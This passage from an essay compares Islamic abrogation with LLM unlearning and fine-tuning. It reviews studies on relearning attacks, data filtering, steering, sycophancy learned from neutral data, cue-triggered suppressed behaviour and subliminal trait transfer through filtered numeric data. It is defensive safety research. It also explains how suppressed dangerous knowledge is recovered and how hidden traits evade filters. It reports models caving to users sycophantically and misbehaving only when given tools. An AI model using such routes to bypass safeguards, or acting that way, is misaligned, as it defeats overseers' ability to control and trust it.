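where σ_k² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. Ordinary unlearning therefore puts most of its effect where retraining can most easily remove it.

Xiao and colleagues propose Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the dominant part of each activation before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor components. They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that makes the outputs of certain layers as unrelated as possible to the original ones. Some versions also use CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from each weight update.

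The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions about cyberattacks and on MMLU, which measures general knowledge. The retraining used separate questions from the same test.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
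| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU achieved little on its own, and CIR made the largest difference. If we count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, retraining brought the model back to 94% of its original level after MLP Breaking, 37% after adding CIR and 20% after adding MCU as well. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first two columns, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that narrowing came from a higher score before retraining, so accuracy after retraining is the better measure.

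A control experiment suggests that the choice of directions matters. When the researchers subtracted 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy after retraining was 37.6%, no better than without MCU.

In the main experiment, which removed 8 dominant components, the model scored 26.4% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with all three techniques and then retraining. Removing 16 or 32 components lowered this to 25.0% and 24.2%, about what guessing would give. These scores are among the best for any method that keeps most of the original weights, and the model lost hardly any general knowledge. Removing only two components, however, gave a worse result than leaving MCU out.

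These results don't establish erasure. The comparison has no model that never learned the subject, so it is unclear whether the 31.6% score on the cyber questions reflects leftover knowledge or something the model learned from the retraining questions. The formula also implies that longer retraining would recover more of the minor components. Xiao and colleagues argue that it would not, because the training signals along those components differ between texts and cancel out. The unlearning's effect is concentrated in small details, but they did not test whether it survives rounding to lower precision.

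### BLADE and the limits of standard scores

A method can do very well on the usual benchmarks and still fail a relearning test. BLADE, published in August 2026, tries to prevent the runaway damage of gradient ascent. It makes the model uncertain about each token in the forget set, but only up to a limit. For a token whose predicted probabilities have entropy H (a measure of uncertainty), the loss is

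max(0, τ·log V − H),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, log V is the highest possible entropy and τ is 0.7. Once uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum, the loss is zero and the pushing stops. Between these steps, BLADE trains the model on the retain set to repair any damage.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about 200 invented authors and then unlearns part of what it learned. The composite score is higher when the model performs well on retained material, gives the forgotten answers low probability, and repeats little of their wording. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B when it had to forget 1% of the questions.

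| | Retained material (higher is better) | Probability of forgotten answers | Overlap with forgotten answers | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the forget set | 0.597 | 0.166 | 0.414 | 0.655 |
| BLADE | 0.599 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.808 |

BLADE gets a higher composite score than the model that was never trained on the material. By the formal standard this is a defect, because unlearning was supposed to make the two models indistinguishable. A model with no training data about an author still produces a plausible sentence with many of the expected words. BLADE gives the correct answer almost no probability and sometimes outputs strings of meaningless tokens, so anyone comparing the two could tell which had been through unlearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues prefer this to a convincing wrong answer, since users can see that the model has no useful answer. That preference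 may be sensible for a product, but it means the composite score does not measure how close a model is to one that never saw the material.

BLADE also resisted most attempts to extract answers through rephrased questions and adversarial prompts. It stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning, while its strongest rival, PDU, collapsed after two. But after one pass of retraining on the forget set, BLADE's composite score fell by an average of 69%, which would take a score of 0.81 to about 0.25. PDU's fell by 61%.

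The test used a single random seed, and its retraining data contained the answers it was checking. It has no result for the never-trained model after the same retraining, so it can't show how much of the fall comes from retained knowledge. Still, one pass through at most 400 questions is very little training, and the researchers themselves describe the method as susceptible to relearning.

BLADE's design is another reason to doubt that it erases anything. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new ones, about 0.2% of the total in a model with 7 billion weights. Switching off the added weights restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage because developers can reverse a mistake. A developer could merge the added weights into the main ones before publishing the model, but that would not protect it against retraining.

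### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee and colleagues instead keep the behaviour of an unlearned model and discard its weights. Their first experiment tests the best case for training on outputs. They trained a small network with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to match the English-only network's predictions on text in both languages until the difference was close to zero.

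During retraining, the formerly bilingual network learned Korean much faster than the English-only one, even though their outputs had matched. This is the result Zhou cites. The researchers found the same with arithmetic, where the unwanted capability was multiplication and division. A network trained from random weights to match the same English-only predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network. Since this network and the formerly bilingual one had learned to give the same outputs, the retained capability must have come from the bilingual network's old weights.

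Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's predictions. In practice no English-only model would be available to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted capability, then distilled the result into a network with random weights. The new network learns only from the suppressed model's predictions, so if those are uninformative for Korean text, it has nothing to learn Korean from.

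The copies relearned far more slowly than the suppressed models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. Results depended on how well the first step worked. On arithmetic, RMU left the suppressed model with 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose. Training the model towards uniform guesses on the forget set instead left it with 80% on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to lose, and produced a better copy.

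Training a copy from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

w = (1 − α)·w_s + α·β·N.

Here w_s is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its strength. The weights don't change when α is 0, and the network restarts from random weights when α and β are both 1. Intermediate settings quickly erode old representations, which prolonged fine-tuning did slowly in Luo and colleagues' networks. Distillation then restores the abilities that the suppressed model still shows.

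More damage made relearning slower but also made repair take more computing. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computing used, and an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the unwanted data, with 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining needs. UNDO saves even more labour, because developers need to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data instead of all of it.

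The evidence from a standard pretrained model is less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B, shrinking its weights by a quarter without adding noise. The model relearned WMDP material more slowly in tests on biology and cyberattacks, under seven kinds of retraining. But its MMLU score fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers blame too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in pretraining. This is plausible because longer distillation worked well in the small networks, but they have not shown it for a model of this size.

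For a very large model, 60% of the computing needed for retraining is still a great deal. The method is easier to justify for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because unlearning beforehand adds little computing. Only the smaller model would lose the capability, though, and the developer would still have the large one.

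## Is it better never to teach the capability?

Developers who have not yet started training can filter the unwanted material out of the pretraining data, and so aim directly for the model that unlearning tries to imitate. Someone who later fine-tunes a filtered model on the subject has to teach the subject, not just uncover what is still there, so the filtered model sets T_0 when measuring savings.

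A model that was never taught a capability may still be easy to teach later. A model trained on most of biology needs less text to learn about pathogens than one trained on none. Filters also miss some text, and models can learn from small amounts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French from short passages scattered through English documents.

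### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured this with the biology questions in WMDP, which stand in for dangerous knowledge but are fairly harmless themselves. Their filter has two stages:

1. A Llama model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. A simple text search then approved every training document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total.
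2. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it judged to be about the unwanted subjects.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they filtered the main stage of pretraining with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. They used the classifier only for one model's final stage, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. All the models, including an unfiltered one for comparison, had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

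A model can score 46% on WMDP, far above chance, by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which they had the models rate each answer without showing them the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

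The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, as RMU does.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about general subjects quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores. The articles are unlikely to have taught the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have kept much of the knowledge, while the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

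Filtering did not help when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Given the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

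### The price of teaching it afterwards

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in computing. The training text may be the bigger expense. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

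Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and most of the relevant data is public. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained such models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses.

The filter worked better as the models grew. One test measured how well a model ranks the effects of mutations. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both correlations rose by about 0.23. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every size, and the most expensive case cost $47 to $79.

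### Finer filters and active suppression

The main follow-up studies on language models in 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* but tried more precise methods. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens, so a useful document could stay in the data without its few medical sentences. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

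The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was one thirtieth. Fine-tuning a model to match the unfiltered one took 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The model therefore sees medical text, but only in steps that make it worse at predicting that text. The table shows how much medical text each model with about a billion weights needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

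| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

If T_0 comes from the filtered model, the savings in the last row are about −19. Filtering had already removed the same documents from ordinary training, so most of this resistance must come from suppression. The resistance grew with model size, from 3 times the filtered model's requirement at 113 million weights to 20 times at a billion. Predictions on general text hardly got worse, though the model lost some knowledge of biology.

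These token counts are much smaller than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the target was easier. The unfiltered model had no fine-tuning on medical papers, so the others could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model kept its advantage over document filtering throughout a longer attack, but its advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end.

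The evidence conflicts on whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more tokens to recover. Glarou and Jaggi found that the number needed after document filtering fell slightly with model size, and Rathi and Radford found that it fell as a share of pretraining.

### Reasons to keep the capability

Developers have practical reasons for keeping a capability they suppress, just as jurists had reasons for keeping a verse whose ruling had lapsed. The most obvious is that filtering the knowledge out of the training data takes it from everyone, including people who need it. Virology helps with vaccines as well as weapons, and someone who repairs software must know how attackers break it.

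Another argument is that a model must understand harmful material to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. They suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

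A model can learn to refuse to discuss a subject it was taught little about, but it may not be able to make finer distinctions. Probes on the filtered models were worse at telling papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to discuss one branch of virology and refuse another may have to teach it both.

The argument is stronger for toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text made a model worse at producing toxicity and at identifying it. But a filter that removed about 9% of the data cut the score for producing toxic text by 18% and the score for identifying it by only 1%.

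Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They varied the posts' share of the data from 0% to 25% and trained two models at each level. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a "toxic" direction as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for one set of prompts.

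| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with toxic data started out worse and ended up better under every treatment. Above 10%, the benefit from steering shrank.

Li and colleagues explain this through the overlap between directions in a model's activations. If v_i is the direction for one feature, with length 1, its entanglement is

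E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j.

If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless subject, steering one unit away from toxicity also moves the activations 0.8 units away from that subject, and the model writes less well about it. In a tiny artificial network, features that were rare in the training data had more overlap, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. The evidence from Olmo is weaker, because probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model with the most 4chan data.

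Strong steering also did more general damage to the model trained with toxic data, raising its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. The weakly steered model trained with toxic data was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and its loss was only 2.65, although the clean model did better on a second set of prompts.

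The researchers also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the other, a gap of 15 prompts that could be due to chance. None of these tests shows whether the toxicity would return under further fine-tuning.

### Knowledge and dispositions

Li and colleagues got better results by including toxic data in training, whereas removing biology data helped O'Brien and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the developer wants to prevent. Detailed scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A model cannot infer the steps of a laboratory protocol from novels and news reports, so filtering out the right documents can prevent the model from learning them. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that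 a model can show without any specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Deception is even harder to leave out of training. Deceiving someone requires knowledge of what is true, what the other person believes and how to write a plausible sentence, and a model learns all of this from ordinary text. A filter that removed every lie would take out much of history and fiction, and would leave the model poor at recognising fraud. Even then, the model could probably work out how to mislead from what it had learned about beliefs and language.

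A model can become more sycophantic when trained on data that contain no sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Yet only 11 of roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

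The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the training answers. For about half of the examples, a large model wrote the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected answers, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained on this half alone, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples barely helped, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

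*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces flattery to earlier stages of training. In the three models it covers, pretraining and fine-tuning on examples had already established much of the flattery, and preference training often added little. The two studies used different tests and models, which may explain the disagreement. Wherever flattery originates, it has no obvious subject for a filter to look for.

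Filtering can still reduce some dispositions. Tice and colleagues lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% by removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining data. Adding stories of well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, and doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models that generalised from safe training data to unsafe behaviour. Filtering and rewriting the data could not prevent this, but inserting comments on safety throughout the pretraining text did.

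These remedies change what a model tends to do but leave the underlying ability in place. A model trained on stories of honest AIs still has the concept of a lie, and OLMo with the labels swapped could still write "You're right, I was wrong." For such dispositions, suppression may be the only practical choice, because erasing the capability would also erase much of what the model has learned about people.

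### Public weights and hosted models

Once developers publish a model's weights, they cannot recall the model or monitor its use. Anyone can fine-tune away its refusals or switch off a safeguard that runs alongside it. Li and colleagues' steering is such a safeguard. If their model trained on toxic data were published, people who skipped the steering would have a more toxic model than the one trained on clean data. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is therefore the better choice for public models, even though $50 of computing may undo it, because the other safeguards cost even less to remove.

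A company that serves its model through an interface keeps control of the weights, so outsiders cannot fine-tune the model unless the company lets them. It can also screen questions and answers. Suppression is safer in this setting, although adversarial prompts sometimes get through. The company also has more reason to keep the knowledge, because it can decide who uses it. Filtering does not stop a model from using the missing material when it is supplied as text, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that this limitation becomes useful here. A provider could serve a filtered model to everyone and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

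Another option is to store the knowledge where the developer can remove it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only part of the time (half the time in their main experiment). Deleting the module afterwards removes most of the model's ability in virology.

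They tested this on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The results were close to those of filtering, including after a short round of fine-tuning on the removed subject. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations of subjects. A related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabelled. Once part of the network specialises in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes that part too.

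| Safeguard | Public weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Users can train it away | Holds unless a prompt gets around it |
| Screening questions and answers | Users can switch it off | Covers every request, with some misses |
| Filtered pretraining | Users must teach the subject or supply it in the prompt | Trusted users lose the knowledge too, unless the company supplies it |
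| Removable modules | The developer can publish the model without them | The company can switch them on for trusted users |

Current practice is more limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, and defers filters for particular harms to future models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which presents the work on modules, says that none of the company's production models use these modules and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

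A very capable model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself. In an online discussion of the modules that Roland and colleagues designed, one reply to this objection was that a model without virology would at least have to use computing power to rediscover it or read up on it. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly the model can learn the subject. The filtering experiments used models of at most 6.9 billion weights, so they do not show how quickly the largest models could do this.

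## Does the classical distinction describe what fine-tuning does?

The proposed comparison pairs a verse's text with a capability and its ruling with a behaviour. Nobody appears to have published this or any other comparison between abrogation and the fine-tuning or unlearning of language models. The nearest work is on making Islamic law computable. *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (2026), for example, designs a formal language for automated legal reasoning from fully vocalised Classical Arabic sentences.

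The comparison therefore depends on how well its terms match. Even a good match could only suggest what to measure in a model, because al-Amidi's defence of verse 2:240 gives no reason to expect that a model can still produce French.

### What plays the part of the text?

At least four things in a language model could correspond to the text of a verse, and the choice changes which mode of abrogation fine-tuning resembles.

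| Counterpart of the text | What happens when fine-tuning stops a behaviour | Resulting mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | They stay in the developer's files | Ruling-only, even after perfect unlearning |
| Weights | They change from the first step | Never ruling-only, unless training freezes the original weights |
| Internal representation | It survives at first and may decay later | Ruling-only early on, full abrogation later |
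| Capability | It often survives | Depends on the result of recovery tests |

The most literal counterpart to the text of a ruling would be the training data, since they are also text, but a trained model does not use them when it produces an answer. If they were the counterpart, a developer who deleted the files would make everything the model does a case of text-only abrogation, without changing any of its answers.

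The model runs on its weights, but fine-tuning alters them. Luo and colleagues found that their networks' weights kept moving away from the pretrained values long after the output had changed, with the distance growing roughly as the square root of the number of steps. LoRA is an exception because it leaves the original weights intact and trains added ones. Merging the added weights into the original ones would turn a preserved text into an altered one, even though the model's answers would stay essentially the same. If the weights are treated as the text, the mode of abrogation therefore depends on how the model is stored.

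It is more useful to treat a network's internal representations as the counterpart of the text. In the artificial grammar, networks stopped using the deleted rules long before they lost their representations of them, so a single training run went from something like ruling-only abrogation to something like full abrogation. But the networks kept some trace of the top-level rules even after the representations had decayed, since they relearned those rules faster than a network with random weights could learn them.

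Capability is what developers most want to know about, and it makes the comparison most informative, but it is a different kind of thing from a text. Anyone can find verse 2:240 in a copy of the Qur'an without knowing how long widows must wait. A tester usually establishes a capability by getting the behaviour to occur, under another prompt or after some retraining. Capability and behaviour are both facts about what a model does, capability over a wide range of conditions and behaviour over a narrow one.

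Lifting a text also differs from removing information, because tilawa is a legal status that words can lose while people still know them. *Al-Nasikh wal-Mansukh Al-Qur'an Al-Kareem*, a translated extract from as-Suyuti's handbook of the Qur'anic sciences, cites an earlier writer on two supplications that left the Qur'an "but not from memory". Muslims still recite them in a night prayer. The words of the stoning verse also survive, in hadith collections.

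As-Suyuti also relays a report that is much closer to the goal of unlearning. Two men who used to recite a certain chapter woke one night to pray and could not remember a letter of it. The Prophet told them it was among the parts of the Qur'an that had been abrogated. Full abrogation resembles erasure only in cases like this, where people forgot the words and the obligation also ended.

### Where the comparison fits

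The comparison is right that an outward effect may not match the underlying record. Finding that no widows waited a year would not show that verse 2:240 had left the codex, and somebody who read only the codex might wrongly conclude that the year still applied. Similarly, a count of a model's French answers and a probe for French can each mislead when used alone.

Parrott quotes al-Juwayni's definition of abrogation as lifting an earlier ruling that would otherwise "remain in effect". This also applies well to fine-tuning, where claims need the same comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A jurist infers what would have happened from the wording of the older verse, while a researcher can train a second copy of the model differently and see what it does.

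The classical distinction gives a reason to run recovery tests, but it does not predict their results. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the pretrained facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, while the speech network that lost its German had to relearn most of it. The distinction applies equally well to both results, so it cannot explain why they differ.

### Where it breaks down

Abrogation changes people's obligations, whereas fine-tuning changes how a model is likely to behave. Verse 4:8 tells heirs to give something to others who are present when they divide an estate. Some scholars held that this ruling had been abrogated. Others replied that it was still in force and people had neglected it, and As-Suyuti agrees. Both sides could agree on what heirs actually did, because a ruling can be in force even when nobody follows it.

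A model's behaviour is more like how people respond to a ruling than like the ruling itself. A ruling is closer to a developer's written policy, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which still applies when the model breaks it.

Likelihood also has consequences that obligation does not. A lapsed ruling does not bind one widow in every 500. If a suppressed answer still comes up once in 500 attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who asks 100 times has a chance of

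1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

of getting it at least once.

A retained verse does not tend to regain its legal force. Muslims have recited the verse on the widow's year for some fourteen centuries without making its ruling any more likely to apply again. A reader may mistake it for current law, but that mistake does not change the law. But suppressed behaviour in a language model can return as a side effect of training for something else, as unsafe answers did when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples.

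Muslims also know which texts they have kept. Uthman deliberately left verse 2:240 in place, and As-Suyuti listed the twenty or so verses he considered abrogated in a poem. No developer could write a complete list of what fine-tuning has left behind, since much of it remains only because the training did not happen to remove it. Developers keep some capabilities on purpose, but a penalty for drifting from the starting model also protects abilities that nobody knows about.

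Abrogation can have degrees, as suppression does. Parrott places it "on a spectrum", since a later verse may only add an exception to an earlier one. As-Suyuti reports that Makki ibn Abi Talib, an eleventh-century scholar, separated old rulings that nobody may still follow, such as confinement for unlawful sex, from those that people may still choose to follow, such as patience towards enemies. He also reports that the judge Ibn al-Arabi thought the first and last parts of verse 7:199 were abrogated while the middle stayed in force.

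These distinctions concern which cases a rule covers and whether an old duty becomes optional or forbidden. For any particular act, a jurist must still choose from a few fixed categories. In a language model, suppression can be partial even for one answer to one prompt. For example, the answer's probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and stay there.

### One set of weights

The dissenters held that a verse and its ruling are inseparable. Al-Amidi's reply to them works because the two are separate. Verse 2:234 could end the one-year rule for widows in 2:240 without changing the wording of 2:240.

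The probability that a language model gives answer y to prompt x, written p_w(y | x), depends only on the prompt and the weights w. Fine-tuning therefore cannot stop a behaviour on a given prompt without changing the weights, and with them the calculation that produced the behaviour. This makes the dissenters' objection stronger against models than it was against verses.

An instruction in the system prompt is closer to abrogation in this respect. If a developer adds "Answer only in English", the input x changes but the weights w do not. The old tendency is intact, and a later text overrides it. Anyone who can see the prompt can see why the model has stopped answering in French.

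The weights also support many abilities, so pushing a model away from one feature may push it away from others, as Li and colleagues argued about toxicity.

Still, experiments on neural networks have partly separated the counterparts of text and ruling, although the dissenters claimed that text and ruling themselves could never be separated. Luo and colleagues' networks could still interpret rules that they had almost stopped writing. After Arditi and colleagues stopped models from refusing, the models kept most of their other abilities. A change to weights that support two abilities can affect one much more than the other.

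### Is a deferred ruling a better match?

Khan describes ruling-only abrogation as the "suspension" of a verse's practical side. A suspended ruling might resume, but jurists who accepted abrogation in the strict sense held that an abrogated ruling could not. If a model behaves well in chat but badly when it has tools, its bad behaviour seems closer to al-Zarkashi's deferred ruling (munsa'), because it can return without new training, just as a deferred ruling can return without a new revelation.

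Experiments on harmless preferences show that a behaviour can depend heavily on its setting. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B to favour particular animals, using data that never mentioned animals. Each training example began with Qwen's default system prompt. In one version, 50.4% of answers mentioned wolves when this prompt was present and 12.9% when it was missing, compared with 8.9% before training.

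When the researchers switched off the added LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, models trained to like cats or eagles showed very little of that preference.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, looked for traces of a preference that did not appear in a model's answers. They tested three models that had acquired a preference for owls under the same default prompt. Without the prompt, none of 180 answers mentioned an owl. Yet on all 20 test questions, the models' activations were still shifted from those of the original Qwen towards those of models trained directly to prefer owls. A control model that had gone through the same process without any owl preference showed essentially no shift.

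The researchers then calculated how the activations of each owl-liking model differed from those of the original Qwen, and added this difference to the original model as it answered. Even with no system prompt, 18.9% of its answers mentioned owls. Because they had measured the difference with the default prompt present, this result does not show what the owl-liking models retain without that prompt. Together with the shift in activations, the result is still fairly good evidence that the preference had been suppressed rather than erased, but it does not show that safety training commonly works this way.

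The match with munsa' is weaker when we compare the reasons a ruling or a behaviour returns. Al-Zarkashi tied patience to a community's weakness, and a jurist can argue about whether a community is weak again. The word "Qwen" has nothing to do with wolves and affects the preference only because it appeared in every training example, so nobody could work out from the purpose of the training when the behaviour would return. The jurists who accept deferred rulings also think God means those rulings to apply again, whereas developers usually hope a suppressed behaviour never returns.

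Many failures do not involve deferral. If safety training in chat never affected what a model does with tools, its misbehaviour with tools never lapsed, so it could not return. Relapse through further training is not deferral either, because the weights have changed, even if the circumstances have not.

Munsa' is the better term for a smaller group of cases in which training removes a behaviour from ordinary use and ties it to a cue. The Hitler persona in the inoculation experiments is the clearest example. The analogy gives developers a reason to look for the circumstance in which a suppressed behaviour would return. Only experiments can show whether a particular model has such a cue, which may be as arbitrary as a product name.

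### A trait that outlasts its text

The translation of As-Suyuti's handbook describes deferred rulings as "made to forget". It uses the same phrase in reporting the scholar Ibn Zufr's view that people forgot the words of the stoning verse while the rule remained. Other writers call this text-only abrogation, which has no obvious counterpart in a model.

A possible counterpart appeared in 2025, when Cloud, Le and colleagues published *Subliminal Learning*. They showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mention it. Nief and colleagues describe the design:

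1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

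In the original experiments, the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models reliably acquired the teachers' preferences. The effect was less consistent in open models. Cloud and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes, while Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1.

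A trait can pass through a long chain of models in this way. Vo and colleagues trained a teacher on text about owls and had it write numbers for the next model. They continued the chain for ten generations, each a fresh copy of Qwen fine-tuned only on its predecessor's numbers. Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers from the first generation and 21.1% from the tenth, but in none of 300 answers from the original model. The researchers ran only three chains, and they chose the teachers for two of them because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter, so the trait might pass less well through other chains.

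The numbers still carry a statistical trace of the trait, so this only resembles a practice that survives after its text has gone. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the numbers in the training data with random draws, copying from the teacher only how often it used each number at the start of an answer. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The filter had removed every word about the trait, but the "text" was still there in a form that people could not read.

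The student's weights also contain the relevant capability. Before the experiment, it could already have described cats and praised them if asked. The training only made such answers more likely, so this is ordinary behaviour supported by a capability. The student never received the teacher's instruction, so it could not lose that instruction as a community can lose a verse.

A trait may change when it passes from teacher to student, whereas jurists who accept the stoning verse hold that its penalty stayed the same after its text was lifted. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained student models from teacher models told to prefer different colours, animals and cities, and measured which answers became more probable. In 678 of 900 tests, some other answer gained more, relative to its starting probability, than the one the teacher had been told to prefer.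 For example, a teacher told to prefer emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

Transfer also works much better between closely related models. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training loss. This holds whatever data the student imitates. Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting point is helpful but not necessary:

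| Pythia teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
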